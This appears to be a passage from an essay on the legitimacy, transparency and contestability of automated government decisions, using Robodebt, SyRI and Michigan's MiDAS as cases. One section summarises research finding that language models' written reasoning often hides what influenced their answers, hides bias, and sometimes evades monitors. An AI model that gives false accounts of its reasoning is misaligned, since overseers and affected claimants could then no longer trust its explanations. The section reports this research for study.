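On Raz's theory, an authority should base its directives on reasons that people already have, as an arbitrator's ruling should sum up the reasons that already bear on a dispute. The directives bind someone if following them is likely to help her comply with her own reasons better than deciding for herself would. They then replace her assessment of those reasons rather than adding one more consideration to it. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) cites Jeremy Waldron's example of a motorist who drives more safely and efficiently by keeping to New Jersey's speed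 limits than by calculating the best speed for each stretch of road.

This fits the official in a benefits office better than it fits the claimant. An official who has to pay people what the law entitles them to, and who errs three times as often as the software, has good reason to defer to it. But the claimant wants money she believes the department owes her, and the error rates don't explain how accepting a refusal would help her do anything she has reason to do.

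A claimant may have reason to support a collective arrangement that pays people accurately, and Raz gives great weight to an authority's ability to coordinate people. But on his theory, a system has authority only over people who would do better by following it. It could have authority over employees with tidy payroll records and none over a self-employed cleaner who knows her own accounts better than it does, and no benefits department could run on that basis.

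David Estlund replies to theories of this kind that expertise doesn't make anyone the boss. A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he objects to the inference that they should therefore rule. Political power is coercive, he argues, so it must be justifiable from every reasonable point of view. As Rondel explains, people who disagree about good outcomes will also disagree about who the experts are and what real experts would recommend.

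To calculate the 2% figure, the department needed a set of cases with known answers. Somebody had to decide whether a boy who sleeps at his aunt's flat four nights a week "normally lives" there. If the answers came from officials' past decisions, the system could score well by copying their mistakes. When the task is adding up wages, no reasonable person disputes the answers, so a low error rate means roughly what it appears to mean. It means less when the decision calls for judgement, because the department has already chosen whose judgement to count as correct.

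Voters can also be wrong. Rondel quotes Estlund's observation that people with systematically racist or sexist views could do worse than a coin flip on questions of race or sex. A legislature can therefore authorise a bad system, so an authorised system should still have to be accurate.

Stephen Darwall objects to Raz with the example of a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore the adviser, but he doesn't have to answer to the adviser for it. Raz can reply that someone may have a duty to follow directives without owing that duty to whoever issued them. This reply is little use to a department, because it expects claimants to answer to it when it sends them a demand. Nathan Adams amends Raz's theory by requiring that an authority be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's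 duties. Software that calculates benefits might be trustworthy, but it is hard to see how it could recognise that responsibility, so a person would have to.

Lazar argues that competence does not confer authority, even when the competent also follow fair procedures. Using power well may give someone a strong claim to authority, but the political community still has to license its use. Simmons supports the same conclusion with the example of a state that seizes another's territory and then governs it well. Most of us think the annexing state still has no right to rule there. Functionalists answer that real annexations bring violence and injustice, and that we may be reacting to those.

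Lazar's example of Apple and Google setting the terms of contact tracing avoids the complication of violence. Accuracy is a good reason to authorise a system, especially when errors leave people without food, but somebody still has to authorise it.

### What governments have authorised

Since 2017, section 155(4) of the German tax code has allowed tax offices to assess tax entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The tax return must include a field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should consider, and an entry there counts as such a reason.

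The general rule for other public authorities, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, is stricter. An authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A separate rule for social benefits doesn't expressly exclude discretion, but it requires the agency to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss.

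The limit on discretion is less clear when a statute is vaguely worded. German courts usually treat a vague phrase as having one correct reading, which the court itself can settle. A phrase like "normally lives" may therefore leave no margin of judgement in the legal sense, even though a programmer needs considerable judgement to turn it into a number of nights.

Australian judges have had to ask whether a computer's output is a decision. In 2014 an official at the tax office keyed details into a template, and the computer produced a letter stating that a taxpayer named Pintarich could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about 839,000 dollars by the end of January. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

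The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official had never reached a conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change when machines do mental work that people once did.

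The citizen lost, and the tax office could disown a letter on which he had relied, even though the majority's view might seem to protect people by implying that software cannot decide their affairs by itself. The same reasoning could also hurt someone who wants to challenge a computer's refusal, because one of the main routes to judicial review in Australia depends on there being a "decision" to review.

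A legislature can solve this by stating whose decision it is. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is for Australian agencies preparing new laws, a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. A natural person, named by position or title, must also have ultimate responsibility. Legislation usually treats the system's decision as made by that person, who is typically a minister or the head of an agency. The note then allows the nominee to be a legal entity, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person. Such a provision settles who is legally answerable for the decision, but it doesn't mean that the minister has considered, or could consider, each case decided in their name.

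In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders, to keep out corruption. But Albania's constitution allows only people who are eligible to sit in parliament to become ministers, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella's appointment therefore confers no authority, and the legal responsibility is Rama's. The title can still mislead. A company that loses a tender may hear that Diella chose the winner, when it needs to know who instructs the system and who can overrule it.

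### Robodebt

When the Australian government introduced Robodebt, its scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, the law already allowed computers to make benefit decisions, but it did not allow the scheme's method of calculating debts.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for the year. The benefits agency had long compared those totals with the earnings people reported, to find those who might have under-reported. Staff usually checked a person's fortnightly pay with the employer before raising a debt. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, software replaced most of that checking. It spread the annual figure evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The agency then asked her to explain any difference, sometimes for jobs she had left years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't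 find her payslips, the system used the average to calculate a debt.

To illustrate the error, suppose a woman earns 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. The full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on the benefit |
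|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings ($13,000 ÷ 26) | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $400 |

The average makes it look as though she was overpaid 200 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, so the system bills her for 2,600 dollars that she does not owe.

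Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and its errors don't always favour the government. If the woman had received the benefit all year with the same earnings, the correct reduction would have been 450 dollars in each of her 13 working fortnights, or 5,850 in total. Averaging would have reduced it by only 200 dollars in each of 26 fortnights, or 5,200. False debts are most likely for people who move between work and benefits, the group unemployment benefits exist to support, because averaging shifts their wages into fortnights when they had none.

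An annual average could give the agency a reason to investigate, but it could not prove that anyone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. Yet the scheme left claimants to disprove the debt. A clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, but software let the agency repeat it hundreds of thousands of times.

Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that the plan was inconsistent with social security law and would need new legislation, according to the July 2023 report of a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 indicated that no new legislation was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected this finding.

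In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the method, and other claimants couldn't learn of the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The government didn't concede the point in court until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a claimant.

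On Lazar's comparison with consent, Robodebt fell far short of informed authorisation, even though an elected government ran it. Parliament had passed a law that measured income by the fortnight, and officials used another measure without asking Parliament. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

When the Federal Court approved a first class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 of them. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) describes people who fell into extreme debt, went without food or took their own lives as a result.

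The first settlement provided about 112 million dollars, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that this was paid out in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, and the government agreed to a second settlement in 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral".

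The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) valued the new Robodebt agreement at 548.5 million dollars, of which 475 million is compensation and the rest is legal and administrative costs. The settlement is in addition to the repaid debts and interest, according to LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be around 3,800 dollars. The New Daily puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion.

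The benefits agency could also have treated the compensation as income for victims who still received benefits, and other rules would have let the government recover part of it. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* sets out the exemptions meant to prevent this. Parliament dealt with the most urgent ones in a bill named after the second case, *Knox*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on an independent website that tracks the Australian parliament, records that the bill entered the House of Representatives on 10 September 2026 and passed the Senate a week later. The department expected payments to begin before the end of the year and an income tax exemption to follow in later legislation.

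### The Australian reforms of 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but promised only to consider acting on these two, as iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government*, counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorised automated decisions. Only some included safeguards. The department consulted the public until January 2025, and in August 2025 its summary of the results, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, described a framework as still under consideration.

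In July 2026, Rowland, Wells and colleagues announced in *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the Attorney-General would lead the government's development of a framework for federal agencies. They gave no date and didn't say whether it would be a statute. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reported that Tim Ayres, the industry minister, spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service. The research centre ADM+S pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended such regulation three years earlier.

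Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced an alternative, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would give agencies no new power to automate, so they would need authority from another law. With some exceptions, they could not automate discretionary judgements. They would also have to assess the risks beforehand and allow officials to override high-risk systems. A public register would list the systems in use, which would help with the problem of Lazar's secret constables.

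Chaney's main example was an automated tool that, for most of a year, made the final decisions on support packages for older Australians. Officials could not override it even when they believed it was wrong. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports Chaney's complaint that the government's eventual remedy covered only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care. Chaney also warned that the national disability insurance scheme was introducing automated tools to determine who qualifies for support and how much they receive.

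Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) supports its case for the bill with a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. Chaney consulted more than 760 people in a single electorate, so the figure is weak evidence of national opinion. But it suggests that authorising these systems by statute hasn't settled the matter for everyone subject to them.

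Neither proposal is in force. The government has announced a plan to develop a framework, and OPAX lists Chaney's bill as before Parliament, with no vote recorded and no stage after its introduction on 7 September. Bills from independent members rarely pass without government support. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require privacy policies to disclose the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make using personal information (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Disclosure will help people find out that a system exists, but it doesn't give the system authority to decide. The government could still choose a code of practice for the rest, which ministers could later change without Parliament's approval.

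## Reasons and explanation: what the public must be able to check

A claimant who learns from a privacy policy that a computer program helped to decide her case still can't tell whether the program applied the law that Parliament passed. Elected ministers backed Robodebt, but most of the people it billed could not see how the agency had calculated their debts, and neither could the voters in whose name it collected them. A community that authorises a system therefore needs some way to check what officials do with it. Philosophers and courts disagree about how much the public needs to know, and about whether the claimant has a right to an explanation of her own.

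### Three sources of opacity

Lazar traces the opacity of computer systems to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. Secrecy is a choice. The maker of the COMPAS risk score keeps the score's workings secret, but a government that buys such a product could insist on disclosure.

A system's complexity comes from the number of its parts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with about 160 pages of documentation, but Lazar points out that any answer might still be due to the training data, several later stages of training or the filters around the model. Perhaps no single person understands the whole system, though a patient team might.

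A machine learning model can remain inscrutable even after it is disclosed and people take the time to study it. It may weigh billions of relations between variables, and its output can jump when one input changes slightly. Even a model that experts can read may not make sense to anyone. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives the example of a child protection tool that rates a family as high risk because of the parents' postcode or shopping habits. The parents would know what had raised the score but not see why it should count against them.

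Problems that are easily blamed on inscrutable models can have simpler causes. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and anyone with the formula and a few real payslips could have found the fault. The carers who miss out on part of their universal credit do so because of ordinary programmed rules. Better methods for interpreting neural networks would not have helped the people affected in either case.

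### Why secrecy undermines legitimacy

Lazar argues that a government would lack legitimacy if its citizens could not possibly check how it uses its power, even if it used that power well. Part of the argument is practical, since citizens can't hold officials to account for exceeding their limits if they can't find out whether it happened.

But officials might keep within their limits even if the public cannot check, so Lazar's argument needs another step. The limits exist partly to preserve equality between citizens and the people who govern them. This equality is a relationship, and a relationship depends partly on how the people in it understand it. Lazar concludes that citizens who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals.

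The right to hold power also depends on publicity. In Lazar's view, the secretly appointed litter constables had no authority, because authority consists partly in other people being able to recognise it. A contractor's software that sends debt notices also lacks authority unless somebody can trace its authorisation back through the department to a statute.

To check any of this, people must know how decisions are made and who makes them, so those who govern must be able to explain their decisions. Lazar thinks they owe the explanation first to the political community, of which the claimant is one member. An agency therefore doesn't have to write an explanation of every decision if it could produce one when asked, and an explanation of the whole system may serve better than thousands of explanations of single cases. Either kind of explanation must be good enough for a reasonably competent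 citizen, who needn't follow the mathematics.

Lazar wants the explanation to cover which rules the system applies, how programmers adapted them, what data it learned from, and whether a trivial change in someone's record would reverse the result. It should also include a trail showing who made which choices and who authorised them. An agency can provide most of this information even if nobody understands the model's inner workings.

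One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that trials can show the drug works, and that patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. Public agencies often can't offer the same assurances. If a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody will learn what the defendant would have done if released. The reply is weaker for a program that only adds up wages, because its results can be checked.

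Another objection is that people who know how a fraud detector works can evade it. Lazar answers that the agency can explain it in confidence to elected representatives, as an army might explain its targeting software. This keeps some control over the agency, but the public has to trust the representatives who hear the explanation.

Brinkmann (2023) raises a more basic challenge in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, doubting that ordinary people can always find out whether power is legitimate. Brinkmann argues that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and that people of average ability sometimes can't detect such injustice. In one example, a talented working-class student of colour drops out of an elite college after years of subtle mistreatment. Both he and his tutors put his dropping out down to a lack of talent. Other injustices come to light only through statistical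 work that few people could do.

Brinkmann is right that publicity can't guarantee that citizens will recognise every injustice. But a more modest version of Lazar's requirement still holds, which is that officials shouldn't make injustices harder to recognise. The DWP had to run an analysis to find the disparities in its fraud model. No claimant could have detected them from her own case, and if the department had kept the analysis to itself, nobody outside it could have either.

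### What the claimant herself is owed

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify its weakest teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs because of it and could find nobody to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) quotes a maths teacher, Sarah Bax, who asked how anyone could justify using a measure they could not explain to evaluate people.

Vredenburgh argues that the teachers lacked informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to those in charge, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected. People need this most in hierarchies they can't realistically avoid, whether or not software is involved. Vredenburgh's other example is Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what he is accused of. Because this interest is so important, and explanations protect it without imposing too great a burden, Vredenburgh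 concludes that each person can demand one. If officials could choose whether to explain, people would depend on the officials' goodwill for that protection.

Vredenburgh asks that people be given a causal explanation of what produced their outcome and a normative explanation of what is supposed to justify it, both in terms of rules. Vredenburgh also wants experts to explain what drives outcomes across the population.

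Lazar describes this individual right as complementary to the public one, and the example of universal credit suggests why both may be needed. The DWP could satisfy the public right by publishing a clear account of how its software treats carers, which a charity could read and members of Parliament could debate. A carer who never saw that account would still miss the extra payment. She needs to see on her own statement that the department has deducted her carer's allowance and added nothing for caring because she hasn't asked for it. But individual statements, however clear, wouldn't have revealed the disparities in the fraud model.

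The philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is a general right to explanation. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure what people want from it, and they see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for other policies based on complicated science. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. How rare they are probably depends on the agency. Nobody knows in advance which decisions are unjustified, so an agency that explained only those would first have to find them some other way.

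Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring explanations can make decisions worse. To be useful to the person affected, an explanation must be true and independently checkable. In their view, insisting on such explanations makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go along. A firm looking for an original designer, for example, might choose worse if it had to state its criteria in advance. The argument is weaker for a benefits agency, because the legislature has already defined who is entitled to the money, than for a tool that predicts which children are at risk, where nobody has a complete list of the signs. Even there, Cordasco and Véliz accept that legality, fairness or trust may require a full explanation.

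Some political theorists ask for more than either Lazar or Vredenburgh. They start from Thomas Christiano's principle, quoted by Brinkmann, that just institutions must be able to "display the fact of their justice to ordinary persons". In their view, officials have authority because they carry out what a democratic legislature decided, so each decision needs a reason that connects the statute to the facts of the case. The person affected and other interested people must have access to that reason.

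A prediction might not contain a reason of this kind. Suppose 80 out of 100 people with records like a claimant's turned out to have been overpaid. That is a fact about those 100 people, and publishing the whole model would not show whether she was overpaid. The figure could be a good reason to check her payslips. If an official then finds undeclared wages in them, the decision to reclaim money rests on those wages, and she can see why she owes it.

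### Purpose, design and the question of who understands them

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr set a much lower standard in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They argue that an American agency can meet its legal duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. A tax authority could say that its model selects returns for audit, that it learned from past audits, and that in tests it found more unpaid tax than the old method. It wouldn't have to show why any particular factor suggests evasion. Pamuk quotes their view that an intuitive link between the inputs and the decision is "not at all required".

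This argument is about what existing law demands, and it may well be correct about that. Pamuk objects that democratic accountability demands more. In Pamuk's view, the more technical explanations that computer scientists have developed don't meet that demand either, because they leave people dependent on somebody else.

When an agency gives a counterfactual explanation, it tells a person what would have changed the result. These explanations are popular because an agency can produce them without showing how its model works. They can also be very useful, since an applicant who learns that she needed another £500 in the bank knows what to do next. But she must take the advice on trust, and whoever chose which counterfactual to give her has steered her behaviour. Pamuk imagines a child protection system telling parents that they could get their child back by moving house or having mental health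 treatment. Few parents would dare to refuse, even if they couldn't see what either step had to do with getting their child back.

Publishing the details of the model creates a different dependence, on the experts who interpret them. The usual techniques for interpreting a model build a second, simpler one to approximate it, and somebody has to judge which features the simpler model should preserve and what the results mean. Officials often can't make these judgments, so they hire outside experts, sometimes from the company that made the system.

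Allegheny County was unusually open about its family screening tool. It released data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe its staff. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its scores, which were smaller in the final decisions only because staff distrusted the tool. Pamuk argues that county officials never publicly defended the trade-offs they had made, so the debate about them stayed among academics.

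Pamuk argues that officials should justify the system as a whole, in public and in ordinary language, including what it is for, what it optimises, which errors it tolerates and who gains or loses. The main example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic had cancelled the exams that decide many British students' university places. It relied partly on each school's past results, and almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools were hurt most. Once the government explained that it had aimed to hold down grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, people could see whose choices had produced the result. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator resigned.

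Pamuk uses this case to argue against Lazar. The algorithm had ministerial authorisation, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, yet the public judged it unfair by a political standard. The criticism seems slightly unfair to Lazar, who also wants officials to disclose hidden value judgements so that people can reject them. The two differ more over who sets the standard, which Lazar derives largely from general principles of good procedure and Pamuk leaves to political argument.

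The A-level case may also make public justification look easier than it is. Hundreds of thousands of families received results on the same morning and could compare them with teachers' predictions, and many knew how to get a journalist's attention. Benefit claimants receive decisions one at a time and often assume the mistake is theirs. Pamuk acknowledges that justification does little without an engaged public and some means of punishing officials, and claimants may have neither.

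### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher worries about where a long series of reasonable decisions to automate might lead. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in it. He chose the word to echo "epistocracy", the rule by experts that Estlund rejects.

In Amazon's warehouses, for example, software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. This wastes less room than sorting by type. Workers understand that purpose, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them.

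Danaher fears that public administration could go the same way. Agencies might adopt systems because they are faster and more accurate, then build new ones on top of them, until nobody understands how the parts work together. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces the scope for both.

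Danaher considers whether citizens would understand a system well enough from a general description, such as that a tax system picks out the people most likely to evade tax. Coglianese and Lehr propose something close to this. Danaher answers that equal citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses, though not every detail. If only the programmers understand those factors, the threat of epistocracy has replaced the threat of algocracy.

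Danaher still does not recommend switching the systems off, because uncollected tax means worse public services and a well-built system might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaces. Danaher weighs the loss of understanding against these benefits and is pessimistic about avoiding it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that this oversimplifies what is wrong with opacity. Volkov argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only because it results in violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. For example, a minister who hides the reasons for a decision may be failing in a duty to answer for it. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that standards developed for human rulers apply to them with less force, and that anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs a new argument.

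Lazar would dispute the starting point, since Lazar counts openness to scrutiny as part of what makes power legitimate. But even if Volkov is right about opacity, the reply does little to help a benefits department. The ministers and officials who run it still have duties to claimants, and they can breach those duties by installing a system they can't explain. Volkov's conclusion matters more for a system with no responsible human behind it. On Pettit's theory that would be a reason for alarm, because claimants would have no one to call to account.

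### Two European judgments

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies pool their records on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to look for possible fraud. It produced reports on people worth investigating, and officials decided what to do next, so its role was advisory on the scale of decision authority. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, it had a specific statutory basis. The government disclosed SyRI's purpose and the kinds of data it used, but kept the risk model and its indicators secret to keep fraudsters from adapting. The government had no duty to tell people that the system had flagged them.

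Civil rights groups and others sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy. The government told them that SyRI was not a self-learning system, but they couldn't check this because it had given them neither the model nor any other objective information. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges couldn't check whether that had led to bias against poor people or migrants. The government did not appeal.

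SyRI came close to the standard that Coglianese and Lehr defend, at least in purpose and general design, but the court required more. It was applying European human rights law, so the ruling doesn't refute their reading of American law. The case also supports Lazar's answer about evasion. A government with a real need for secrecy could have shown the model to the judges in confidence. The court ruled before anyone had established that SyRI had wronged a particular person, which fits the idea that a whole community can have a complaint about a system it can't check.

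The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the individual's right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers had long disputed what this phrase meant.

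The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step would not. If the credit company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

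Public authorities in the EU are subject to the same law. Vredenburgh would welcome much of the judgment, and its rejection of raw formulas matches Pamuk's doubts about technical disclosure. But the court also endorsed counterfactual explanations, which Pamuk thinks can leave people following instructions they can't assess. For example, a woman who learns that two more years at the same address would have improved her score still doesn't know whether her address should count.

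The right also belongs only to the person concerned, and applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But the right may not cover a system that only suggests whom to investigate. For such a system, people would need something like the SyRI ruling, which made the government answer for SyRI as a whole.

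### Whether a language model's reasons are its real reasons

A language model can write a clear explanation of any decision in seconds, but the explanation may be false. The model can also give one of Vredenburgh's two sorts of explanation without the other. For example, a letter refusing a claim may contain a sound legal justification for the refusal but a false account of what caused it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a note that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further training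 that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more honest at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault in ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked the question in reverse. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and produced a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. Contradictions this blatant seem to become rare as models improve.

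Bias may be harder to spot. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had models screen job applicants, using realistic details about the employer. Otherwise similar candidates' chances of an interview differed by up to 12% depending on their apparent race and sex, and the models tended to favour black and female candidates. The written reasoning cited ordinary qualifications and gave no sign of this bias, so an official who read the reasons one by one would have found nothing wrong with them.

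*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is somewhat more encouraging. It found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without written reasoning. An entitlement calculation with a dozen steps might be such a task, but deciding whether a child "normally lives" somewhere probably isn't, because a model can reach a view at once and find the arguments afterwards. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may no longer hold, and a department would have to test the model it uses.

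People also invent reasons after the fact, and it would be unfair to hold software to a standard that no caseworker meets. Lazar replies that institutions can show what evidence a decision-maker had, what procedure she followed and whether she treated like cases alike, all without reading her mind. An agency can do the same for a language model. It can also run a test that it couldn't run on a caseworker, by giving the model the same file a thousand times with one detail altered. This test doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, though Lazar notes that race is so bound up with the rest of a person's life that changing one entry may not isolate its effect.

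Suppose an aunt looks after her nephew four nights a week, and a language model writes the letter refusing her claim. The stated reason is that four nights out of seven don't amount to "normally" living with her. She can dispute this reason, and a tribunal can decide whether it is a correct reading of the law. But neither of them can tell from the letter whether the model would have accepted the same four nights from a family with a different surname. To find out, someone with access to the model has to change the name and run the claim again.

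## Contestability: what an appeal needs in order to work

A right of appeal can exist in law and still correct almost no mistakes. Governments often point to this right when critics ask what happens to people whose cases their software gets wrong, since someone can appeal even if she can't tell why a model refused her claim. Pettit would consider the right important because contesting decisions is one of the checks that keep officials from dominating people. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes it a condition of perceived legitimacy and argues that people need an impartial review, with remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

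### From the notice to the rule

Suppose a department's program has refused the aunt because her nephew sleeps at her flat only four nights a week. She needs notice of the refusal, through a channel she uses, while she still has time to act. She needs the reasons, because she can't tell from "not eligible" whether the problem is the nights, the boy's age or her own income. She also needs to see the evidence. If the department took the number four from a school form, she can't correct it until she sees the form. And she probably needs help, if only from an adviser who knows that the legal test is "normally lives" and doesn't include a five-night minimum.

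An appeal should go to an independent forum outside the department that can decide the case afresh. It is fair to ask a claimant to show that she qualifies, but a department that says she owes money should have to prove the debt and answer for mistakes in its own records. It should also suspend enforcement while she appeals, or she may lose her home before she wins. Some people will appeal only to put off paying what they owe, but the state can usually wait for the money more easily than a claimant can do without it.

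To give her a remedy if she wins, the forum must be able to change the decision and order payment. But the five-night rule will still be in the program. Unless somebody corrects it, the department will keep refusing families like hers, and each will have to start its own appeal from the notice.

An appeal usually fails if any one step fails. Correcting a wrong decision takes seven steps, leaving aside suspension and the correction of the rule. If each step worked for nine people in ten, and the failures were independent, fewer than half would get through all seven.

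### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began letting a computer system decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched claimants' records for discrepancies. When it found one, it flagged it, issued a questionnaire, and then used logic trees to reach a finding, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. MiDAS could also collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages, which puts it at level 4 on the scale of decision authority. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

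*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals ruling from the Sixth Circuit in a suit by claimants, describes one of the system's rules. MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned something. A woman who worked through January, lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings in February would meet that condition. The mistake resembles Robodebt's, since both systems drew conclusions about a short period from earnings over a longer one. But MiDAS also accused people of dishonesty and added penalties.

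The first failure was in notifying claimants. The agency posted its questionnaires and findings to their online accounts, but MiDAS searched back over six years of claims, so many of the findings concerned benefits that people had stopped receiving long before. The Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes the case of Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013 and no longer checked his account when the agency ruled against him in July 2014. With penalties and interest, the bill came to more than $8,000. When he appealed in April 2015, the agency at first rejected the appeal as late. It intercepted his tax refunds in May, then decided in his favour in November.

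People who did see the questionnaire learned little from it, because it didn't give the basis for the suspicion. It was also multiple choice, which left no room for an explanation such as "I lost my job on the last day of January".

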